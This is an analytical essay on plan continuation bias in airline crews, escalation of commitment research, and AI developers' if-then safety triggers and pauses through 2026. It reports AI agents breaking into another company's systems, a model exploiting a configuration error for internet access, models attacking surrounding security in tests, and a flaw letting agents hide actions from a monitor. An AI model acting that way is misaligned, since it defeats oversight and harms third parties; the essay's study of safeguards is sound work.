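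The crew adjusted to each new problem. When the wind shifted, they changed runways, and when they lost sight of the airport, they switched to instruments. They discussed whether they could legally land in such a wind, but according to Dismukes they never discussed abandoning the approach. Near the end, the first officer thought of telling the captain to give up the approach. If he spoke, his voice was too soft to hear, as Dismukes and his colleague Benjamin Berman wrote in a 2006 article for the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit.

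By then, giving up would also have meant flying through the storm. The crew could have turned away more safely half an hour earlier, but they had much less evidence then that they needed to.

### Why experienced crews press on

Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, examined an official review of 37 US airline accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause. Bad tactical decisions contributed to 25 of them, and about three quarters of those decisions were to continue with the original plan despite signs that conditions had changed. Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006), in *The Limits of Expertise*, reviewed 19 later accidents that investigators had blamed mainly on the crew and found plan continuation bias in at least nine.

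Orasanu and Martin suggest four reasons why flight crews carry on with a failing plan. The signs of trouble may be ambiguous, especially when conditions worsen gradually. Crews may underestimate a risk because they have survived similar ones before. Safety may conflict with arriving on time or saving fuel. Under stress, crews may not think through what will happen if they continue. Ambiguity also makes stopping harder to justify, because a pilot who diverts to another airport causes a definite delay to avoid an accident that might never have happened.

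Workload adds to the problem as the goal gets closer, an effect Berman and Dismukes describe as snowballing. An aircraft that is too high or too fast needs more corrections and leaves less time to make them, and stress narrows the pilots' attention. They react to each event and stop asking whether the landing will work. The crew of Flight 1420 had been awake for more than 16 hours, and their last two and a half minutes were so busy that they never finished the landing checklist.

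Experience can make this worse, because most deviations from the rules end well. If a shortcut leads to disaster once in 1,000 times, someone who takes it 50 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing no disaster (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95), and may conclude that the rule against it is too strict.

Accident reports can't show how often pilots carry on and land safely, as Orasanu and Martin acknowledge. Other data suggest they often do. Dismukes cites a radar study in which airliners commonly flew through thunderstorms on their way in to land. So the accident crews may have behaved much like other crews and been less lucky. If so, airlines can't solve the problem by getting rid of a few reckless pilots.

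### A written trigger that most crews ignore

American Airlines had no explicit policy that required the crew of Flight 1420 to abandon the landing. Many airlines have such a policy. They call an approach stable if the aircraft is on course, at the right speed and rate of descent, and set up for landing by a certain height, often 1,000 feet. If the approach fails any of these criteria, most policies require the crew to go around (climb away and try again).

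Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, written for the Flight Safety Foundation, that about 4 percent of approaches are unstable. Crews should go around, meaning abandon the landing, in all of these cases, but they do so in only about 3 percent of them. Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent roughly half of all airline accidents, though they call the studies behind this figure somewhat subjective.

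An accident in March 2000 shows how people can ignore the trigger. Southwest Airlines required its aircraft to be stable at 1,000 feet, but at that height Flight 1455 to Burbank, California, was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the proper rate. The captain thought he could still land. The first officer saw that the aircraft was outside the limits but stayed silent because the captain was already trying to correct it. The aircraft crashed through the fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a service station. Nobody died, but two passengers were seriously injured.

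To find out why crews continue, Blajev and Curtis used a survey of 2,340 pilots about their most recent unstable approach. Pilots who had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around were randomly assigned to recall one or the other. Those recalling a landing rated the danger they had perceived at the time as 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those recalling a go-around. Fewer than half of the crews that landed had discussed going around. Pilots who went around were about four times as likely to remember someone prompting the crew to do so.

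The pilots who landed said their own experience had influenced them most. Company pressure scored near the bottom of the scale, and fatigue made no difference. They may have underestimated the pressure, since Dismukes argues that it can change how pilots perceive a risk without their realizing it. Fewer than half expected their company to reprimand them for landing from an unstable approach. Many also thought the rules were unrealistic, because they believed they could still correct the aircraft's speed below 1,000 feet. In hindsight, though, they tended to agree that they should not have landed.

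The pilots were describing their own past decisions, so hindsight may have affected their answers. Random assignment made the two groups of pilots similar, but their flights still differed. The flights that went around had more wind shear and more wet or icy runways, so some of the difference in perceived danger may reflect a real difference in danger.

The pilots' objections to the rule also have some merit. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome. In the accident data, just over half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had made a fully stable approach, so following the rule at 1,000 feet would not have prevented those accidents. Blajev and Curtis want to revise the criteria as well as enforce them. For example, an airline might require a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the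 runway. They would let crews agree before the descent to allow ten seconds if the runway is long and dry, under conditions the airline has set.

Managers had mostly done little about the problem. A similar survey for managers drew 880 visits but only 164 completed forms, which Blajev and Curtis take as a sign that managers weren't interested. But a couple of airlines told them privately that their crews nearly always followed the rule. If that is accurate, a written trigger can work, and the 3 percent figure results from how most airlines manage theirs.

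### Escalation of commitment

Pilots have minutes to decide, but people also persist with failing plans when they have plenty of time. When people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it, psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at an invented company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while the others learned that a different executive had already chosen. The students then saw the chosen division's results for the next five years, either good or bad, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen bad results gave the chosen division about $13 million on average. The other three groups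 gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

A division in trouble may need more research money, so the students who gave it more weren't necessarily making a mistake. But students who had not made the first choice saw the same poor results and gave less. Staw argued that people who feel responsible for a decision want to prove they were right. He added in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (1981) that people can often recover a loss by investing more, so each further investment is tempting and a cycle can develop.

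Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Preregistered experiments in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported his finding. So feeling responsible probably makes some people persist in some situations, but the original result is too uncertain to predict what a particular company would do.

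Other evidence suggests that people value things more highly after working for them. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had people earn a lottery ticket by completing a task, then offered to exchange it for a clearly better one. Most accepted, but 23 percent kept the worse ticket. People's tendency to overvalue what they own explained only about a third of the effect.

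Responsibility for the first decision is only one possible reason people carry on with a failing plan. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis of decades of research, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) covered many others, which they grouped into features of the project, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressures and the structure of the organisation. On this view, a company could keep funding a failing project even if nobody in it felt the need to justify the original choice.

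### When persisting is sensible

Money already spent should not affect a decision, but the cost of finishing should. Suppose Okafor's company has spent $8 million on its monitor and needs another $3 million to finish it. A different design would work equally well and cost $5 million from scratch. The company should finish the first monitor, even if it would never have started had it known the total would be $11 million. In general, finishing is the better choice if

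V₁ − C₁ > V₂ − C₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the first and second monitors once they work, and C₁ and C₂ are what each still costs. The $8 million doesn't appear. If new tests show that the first monitor misses half of the sabotage that the second would catch, V₁ falls, and the company may do better to switch.

The remaining cost of a project shrinks as work proceeds, so it often makes sense to continue when the project is nearly finished. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company that continues at that stage is being sensible or stubborn. Michael Bowen argued in 1987 that many escalation experiments had a similar weakness, because the participants received mixed evidence and persisting was a reasonable choice, even if it looked bad afterwards.

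Continuing a failing project can also be rational for a manager but bad for the company. In *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, Desai and Chulkov distinguish rational from irrational escalation in computing projects that run over time and budget. A manager whose career depends on a project may hide that it is failing. Teaching this manager about bias would not help, because the manager has not misjudged the project. AI developers may have a similar incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a danger threshold, since they would then have to act on it.

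### What helps people stop

In 1997 William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin tested several remedies on managers deciding whether to keep a failing new product. Better information did little to make the managers drop it. Committing in advance to a stopping rule helped, as did handing the decision to someone who had not made the original one.

Pilots also have a stopping rule, and most of them ignore it. This is probably because they have broken it many times without harm and expect nobody to object, whereas people in an experiment are given a new rule and gain nothing by breaking it. The experiment shows that a stopping rule can change a decision, but the aviation data suggest that this effect can disappear once breaking the rule becomes normal.

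Some of the evidence for bringing in a new decision-maker comes from real organisations. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, tested two remedies in a working organisation. They found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones, but reducing the risk of failure did not reduce escalation. Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks with new senior managers were more willing to write off bad loans. New managers may be too willing, though, because they can blame the losses on their predecessors and start with a cleaner record.

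In a 2022 paper, Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt examined whether changing who is responsible makes people less likely to escalate their commitment to a failing plan. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists the paper's results as mixed. Handing a decision to someone new therefore seems worth trying, especially when one person has defended it for a long time, but it doesn't seem reliable enough to use alone.

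Aviation researchers have made further suggestions, though these have been tested less. Dismukes advises pilots to decide their limits before they get busy, such as the fuel level at which they will stop circling a storm and go elsewhere. Berman and Dismukes want crews to ask early what will happen if their assumptions are wrong, how they will find out, and whether they will find out in time. Army planners who use assumption-based planning ask much the same questions, but they have years to answer them.

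Blajev and Curtis think automatic warnings could be the most effective remedy, because nobody has to interpret the situation or contradict a captain. If an airline can't install them, they favour calls that a pilot must make on every approach. When pilots speak only if something is wrong, silence may mean that the approach is stable, that nobody has noticed a problem, or that the first officer is afraid to mention it. They also want airlines to set targets for obeying the rule and to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew.

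### What this could mean for an AI developer

None of these studies covered an AI company, so applying them to one involves inference, and there is little direct evidence. OpenAI's pause of its long-task model in 2026 shows that a developer can stop, but the model was only in limited internal use, so pausing it was probably much less disruptive than withdrawing a product would have been. Miles Brundage's complaint about OpenAI's readiness to release models is evidence on the other side, but it is one former employee's opinion.

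A detailed plan could lock in a research agenda through the kind of responsibility that Staw studied. Suppose a company publishes a five-year plan to control its models by reading their written reasoning, and hires forty people to carry it out. In the third year, tests suggest that models often leave what influenced them out of that reasoning. The scientist who proposed the plan has to decide whether to continue it, and the forty people advising her have built their careers on it. She might propose another year of work on making the reasoning more honest. That could be the right decision, but somebody who had not proposed the plan should probably make it.

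Approaching a release date is like landing an aircraft. The work is heaviest in the last few weeks, particularly if the schedule was too optimistic, and problems tend to arrive one at a time. For example, an evaluation might finish late, a tester might leave, or a result might be ambiguous. The team can work around each problem without anyone asking whether to postpone the release. The comparison is imperfect because an aircraft can't stop in the air, while a company can take a week to think, though only if somebody has the authority to move the date.

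A safeguard can fail so gradually that no single result reaches the trigger. Okafor's trigger fires if the monitor misses more than five of the 500 acts she plants each month. Suppose it misses 2, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 5 over six months. The trigger never fires, but the total is 23 misses in 3,000. If the monitor's true miss rate had stayed at 0.5 percent, she would expect 15 misses, and chance would produce 23 or more only about 3 percent of the time. She could catch this with a second trigger based on the six-month total, chosen before the results come in.

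A company without a safety plan still has a product plan, with a release date, promised features and customers waiting. Opponents of detailed plans can use all of these examples, since a company can't become attached to a safety plan it never wrote. But when safety evidence is ambiguous, its staff will probably carry on with the product plan, with no written point at which to stop. Similarly, the crew of Flight 1420 had a destination and were running late, but their company had not told them when they must give up.

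Judging by Flight 1455, writing a trigger down would not have been enough either. A developer that wants staff to obey a trigger could first ask the people who will apply it whether they think it is reasonable. It could also record every time the trigger fires and what happens next, including when staff carry on and nothing goes wrong. The developer could then calculate its own version of the 3 percent figure without waiting for an accident.

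## What happened when AI developers set triggers in advance

AI developers have about three years of experience with written triggers, mostly at Anthropic and OpenAI, while airlines have decades of data on whether pilots obey such triggers. Most of what outsiders know about the AI developers' experience comes from the companies themselves. Their triggers are if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if an AI reaches a stated capability.

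### The first promises

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to AI companies. The idea appealed partly because people who disagreed about the size of the danger could still agree on what to do if a test revealed it. METR also suggested an escape clause that would let a company carry on if its rivals were rushing ahead, as long as it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

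Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that this was because safeguards were hard to specify for models several generations away. Under the policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay a release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures.

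OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The December 2023 version of OpenAI's framework allowed further development only of models whose risk OpenAI rated "high" or lower after taking safeguards into account. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, eleven companies besides Anthropic now have such frameworks.

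### Acting because nobody could rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. The main condition for using them was that a model could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, including classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

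Anthropic then looked for better evidence, partly by supporting a large trial in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, and Anthropic says such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of danger. A model is High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It did so as a precaution in both cases,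 without definite evidence that either model had crossed the threshold.

In all three cases the written rule determined roughly what would happen after a threshold was crossed, but staff had to judge whether to act as if it had been. They did so as a precaution. This counts in favour of if-then commitments, since staff could just as easily have treated ambiguous evidence as a reason to wait. But a company that acts because it can't rule out a danger has little evidence to show anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and rivals to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

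The required safeguards were also open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, called the High standard "super vague" because nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, says staff there interpreted the ASL-3 security standard in two ways. One interpretation was achievable but not very ambitious, and he thought the more ambitious one was not reasonably achievable.

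### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which kept the existing safeguards but dropped the commitment to pause if the company couldn't meet the higher ones. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from state-backed thieves is now a recommendation. Anthropic will adopt stronger protections against such theft if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also began publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals that it can miss without breaking a promise.

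Anthropic's first reason was that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and the science of evaluation wasn't good enough to determine whether a model had crossed one. Second, governments had moved slowly, and US federal politics had shifted towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

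Rivals had copied the policy's general form but had not joined Anthropic in accepting the most demanding requirements. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's main justification was therefore its familiar argument against slowing down alone.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published a personal account on the same day. He wrote that he had wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, to test practices that laws might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause, he wrote, had never been a core goal. He reports some success with safeguards. Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help) needed work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have built them to the same standard without the policy. He isn't sure the defences were worth so much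 effort.

Anthropic's leaders, however, saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next, higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be secure against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models tightly enough to have much the same effect. He thought Anthropic should do neither. Under the old policy, staff would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed.

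A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. Let q be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, H the cost to the company of leaving a dangerous model without the required safeguards, and C the cost of applying them. Declaring the threshold crossed is then worthwhile on average only if

q × H > C, which means q > C / H.

If H is 100 and new classifiers cost 2, the company should act when it thinks there is more than a 2 percent chance of a crossing. If the required response is a long pause that costs 80, it will wait until it is more than 80 percent sure, and ambiguous tests may never make it that sure. The same evidence can therefore lead a company to switch on a classifier and decide against a pause, without anyone lying about the results. H also covers only the company's own losses, which may be much smaller than everyone else's.

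Williams and Freund consider three options that Anthropic had: keep its promise and pause, keep it but use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. The escape clause began in 2023 as an exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second version of the policy widened it to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Using it would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own model added little risk, even if that was untrue. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, but came to prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They still think that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

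### A promise that people relied on

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he still calls the promise broken, and argues that Anthropic had benefited because people relied on it. Some of them decided whether to support or work for the company based partly on its commitments.

His best evidence is a set of comments by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Hubinger has since said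 that he was defending the clarity of the conditions, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them. Karnofsky accepts that the complaint is probably partly true, but is surprised by how few specific examples he has seen of who promised what to whom.

Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept its word. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company that breaks promises should answer for it. Mowshowitz adds that if a commitment depends on what rivals do, the company should say so prominently from the start, which would also give the rivals a reason to join. The earlier policy treated a rival's recklessness as an exception, but he points out that under version 3.0, Anthropic may be the first to pass a dangerous threshold.

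In the critics' view, Anthropic lacked the will to pause under competitive pressure. Ambiguous tests may explain why it found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they don't explain why it would carry on if it knew. Karnofsky's account supports the critics here, because he opposed a long unilateral pause on its merits. Sam Bowman of Anthropic gives a milder explanation, that the company misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026.

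Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, and has a private document describing them. But he has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into conditions precise enough to commit to, since they depend on the political climate and on who would find the evidence convincing. This is the same argument made against detailed plans. Critics can fairly answer that publishing a rough version would at least let other people look for mistakes in it.

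### Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI faced a clearer case in August 2026. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It had not specified any when it published the framework in 2025.

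On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and let the rest continue (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of its cyber capabilities.

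The evidence then became much firmer than it ever had in biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical.

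Cybersecurity risks are easier to judge than biological ones because an attack on a test computer either works or doesn't, and testing it doesn't require making a weapon. Astra therefore shows that developers can write a fairly exact threshold for some dangers and recognize when a model crosses it.

The response is harder to assess because the rule is too loose to settle whether OpenAI followed it. OpenAI announced the crossing and the adequacy of Astra's safeguards in the same post, so at no point had it confirmed the crossing while still lacking the safeguards. On a strict reading, it should have halted all work on the model on 7 August. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the crossing, and that the controls it was introducing were the missing standard.

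OpenAI supported its conclusion with test results. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none. But OpenAI didn't compare these results with a pass mark set beforehand, so in effect it decided what its if-then commitment required after the condition had been met.

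It is also unclear who is responsible for the commitment. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, just before these events. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Pauses that no threshold called for

Most of the pauses in 2026 were responses to something an AI had done. In July, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and, for Anthropic, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Reinforcement learning, in the second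 and third rows, is training by trial and reward.

| What stopped | Stated reason | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which OpenAI's leading models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The July break-in | Gradual, as OpenAI checked or changed each kind of work |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | The break-in and early results from Astra | After two weeks, with stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
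| OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same | 28 August, under new safety and security requirements |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | The September incident | 1 October, after AI agents had tried to break out and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found |
| Early training of Anthropic's next model, and general release of new advanced models | Time for safety work, with no particular incident | Training due to start in January 2027, six weeks late |

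OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

Except where they concerned Astra's abilities, these decisions seem to have been ad hoc. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development based on a model's capabilities, but the incidents involved models' behavior. The July break-in also showed that OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

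This partly supports the case for responding as evidence arrives. A company without a suitable trigger noticed a problem, stopped expensive work, repaired its defences and started again. But it stopped after its agents had broken into another company, and responding that late is acceptable only for failures that a developer can survive and learn from.

Afterwards OpenAI wrote a much more exact trigger. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of an important security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, as it does in Lindgren's plan when a test result is missing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running it.

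The rule works only if the monitor detects the violation. In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Anthropic's delay came nine months after it gave up its commitment to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a proactive step, and the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its model weights. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks the industry must slow down. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. Anyone with access to the dates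 can check whether the company follows this rule, which doesn't depend on a disputed test.

Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Six weeks may be too short to count as extended. Amodei described the company's delays as costly, but Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's trading is weak evidence against the idea that investors will always punish a developer for slowing down.

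### Too exact, too vague or too costly

The view that triggers were too exact has the least support, because the levels that Anthropic abandoned were the ones it had never properly defined. Anthropic does now call it "overly rigid" to specify safeguards for much more capable models in advance, and Karnofsky gives an example of rigidity at a lower level. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. He isn't sure this was better than broader protection against many threats.

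Vagueness explains more of the record, including the ambiguous biology results, the two interpretations of ASL-3 security, the dispute over what High safeguards have to achieve, and the missing standard for Critical. The Astra case suggests that developers can set more exact conditions where a test has a clear outcome, and the 30-minute rule shows that they can set exact responses too. Better wording would help less in biology, where even a laboratory trial did not settle the question.

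How burdensome a response would be explains differences in developers' behavior that the vagueness of the triggers can't. Developers applied classifiers and tighter security on incomplete evidence, and accepted delays of weeks. When the next step looked like a pause of years, Anthropic changed its policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also decided to rewrite its framework as models approached or reached the Critical thresholds, though OpenAI said it wanted a broader approach with stronger safeguards. A rewrite at that point can be an honest response to new knowledge or a way to avoid a burdensome promise, and outsiders often won't be able to tell which. No developer has yet clearly crossed a threshold that required it to stop for a year, so nobody knows whether any of them would.

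If competition is the main obstacle, rivals could agree on the same triggers. OpenAI's leaders have proposed something like this, with limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities and a duty to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the plan in Greek. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but left open who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A company would lose less ground to rivals by obeying a shared trigger than by obeying its own, but a shared trigger would need a better measurement, because each company would have to trust its rivals' results as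 well as its own.

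## Whether current developer statements amount to adaptive plans

Critics accuse AI developers of promising to adapt without saying what findings would make them change their plans, or what they would do then. Anyone can check this by comparing the companies' documents with the eight parts of an adaptive plan: a goal, assumptions, signposts, triggers, prepared actions, lead times, an owner and a rule for revision. These parts come mainly from flood planning. Anthropic has published the most detail, so critics have the most to examine in its documents. A company that published less would avoid some of the criticisms below without being any safer.

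### Anthropic's thresholds and who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is the ninth version in under three years. It has four thresholds. One covers AI that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and another covers AI that could replace the few hundred specialists able to develop new ones. A third covers AI that a company relies on so heavily, and gives so much access, that the AI could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The last covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams.

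Anthropic's own plans for a threshold can fall well short of what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, when AI can help develop new weapons, Anthropic will extend its current protections to more kinds of use. For the industry, it recommends that developers show that even a well-funded group could not get much help from the model by misusing or stealing it. That would probably require about the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

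The policy has clear rules for who decides and for revision. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, must also approve. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that must discuss any thresholds crossed, safeguards changed and goals missed. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether the company followed its own procedures.

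The triggers are weaker, because Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, which resembles a safety case like the one for the Nimrod aircraft. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and also decides what counts as one. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts, and would ultimately like third parties to judge.

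### The trigger for automated research

Anthropic will treat the threshold for automated AI research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if AI progress has doubled in speed or is about to, automation is a plausible main cause, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each year, so a doubling would make it 81 times as effective in a year.

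Anthropic has clarified this threshold twice since February 2026. In April it explained that researchers becoming twice as productive would not meet the threshold, because AI progress itself has to double. In July it excluded cases where AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". An adaptive plan is supposed to improve through revisions like these, and the public change log shows each one and the reason for it.

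But outsiders still can't easily tell whether the trigger is close, because the policy doesn't name the measure of overall progress that has to double. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That sounds much like the second situation. Yet a month later, Anthropic still said automated research could plausibly arrive as soon as early 2027. Both statements may be true, since "drastically faster" could mean less than twice as fast.

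This trigger may also come too late. If Anthropic needs six months of measurements to confirm that the rate of progress has doubled, AI will by then have advanced as much as it previously did in a year. The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling, but Anthropic would then have to predict it.

Anthropic's first policy did include some lead time. It called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold, measured in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If effective computing power grows by a factor of g each year, the warning in years is

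t = ln 6 / ln g.

This gives about ten months of warning with ninefold growth and about five with 81-fold growth. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That avoided false precision, but version 3.4 does not replace the figure with another lead time. Anthropic says it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds with milder responses, but it has not yet set any for automated research.

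### When Anthropic would delay

Anthropic still has conditions for holding back a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay can also end if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

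So developers do sometimes say what would start or end a pause. But the conditions leave out the hardest case, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the conditions don't cover.

Doubt about rivals' safeguards also favours carrying on. Suppose four rivals have comparable models, and Anthropic thinks each has an independent 90 percent chance of having adequate safeguards. The chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which is hardly strong evidence, so Anthropic would have no commitment to wait. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, doubt leads to a pause instead.

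### Dates on the roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) revised on 19 October, has the dates that the policy lacks. The company wants AI to investigate attacks on some of its products with little or no human help by January 2027. It also wants central records of all critical AI development by then, which AI would search for signs of theft or sabotage. It aims to have made most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

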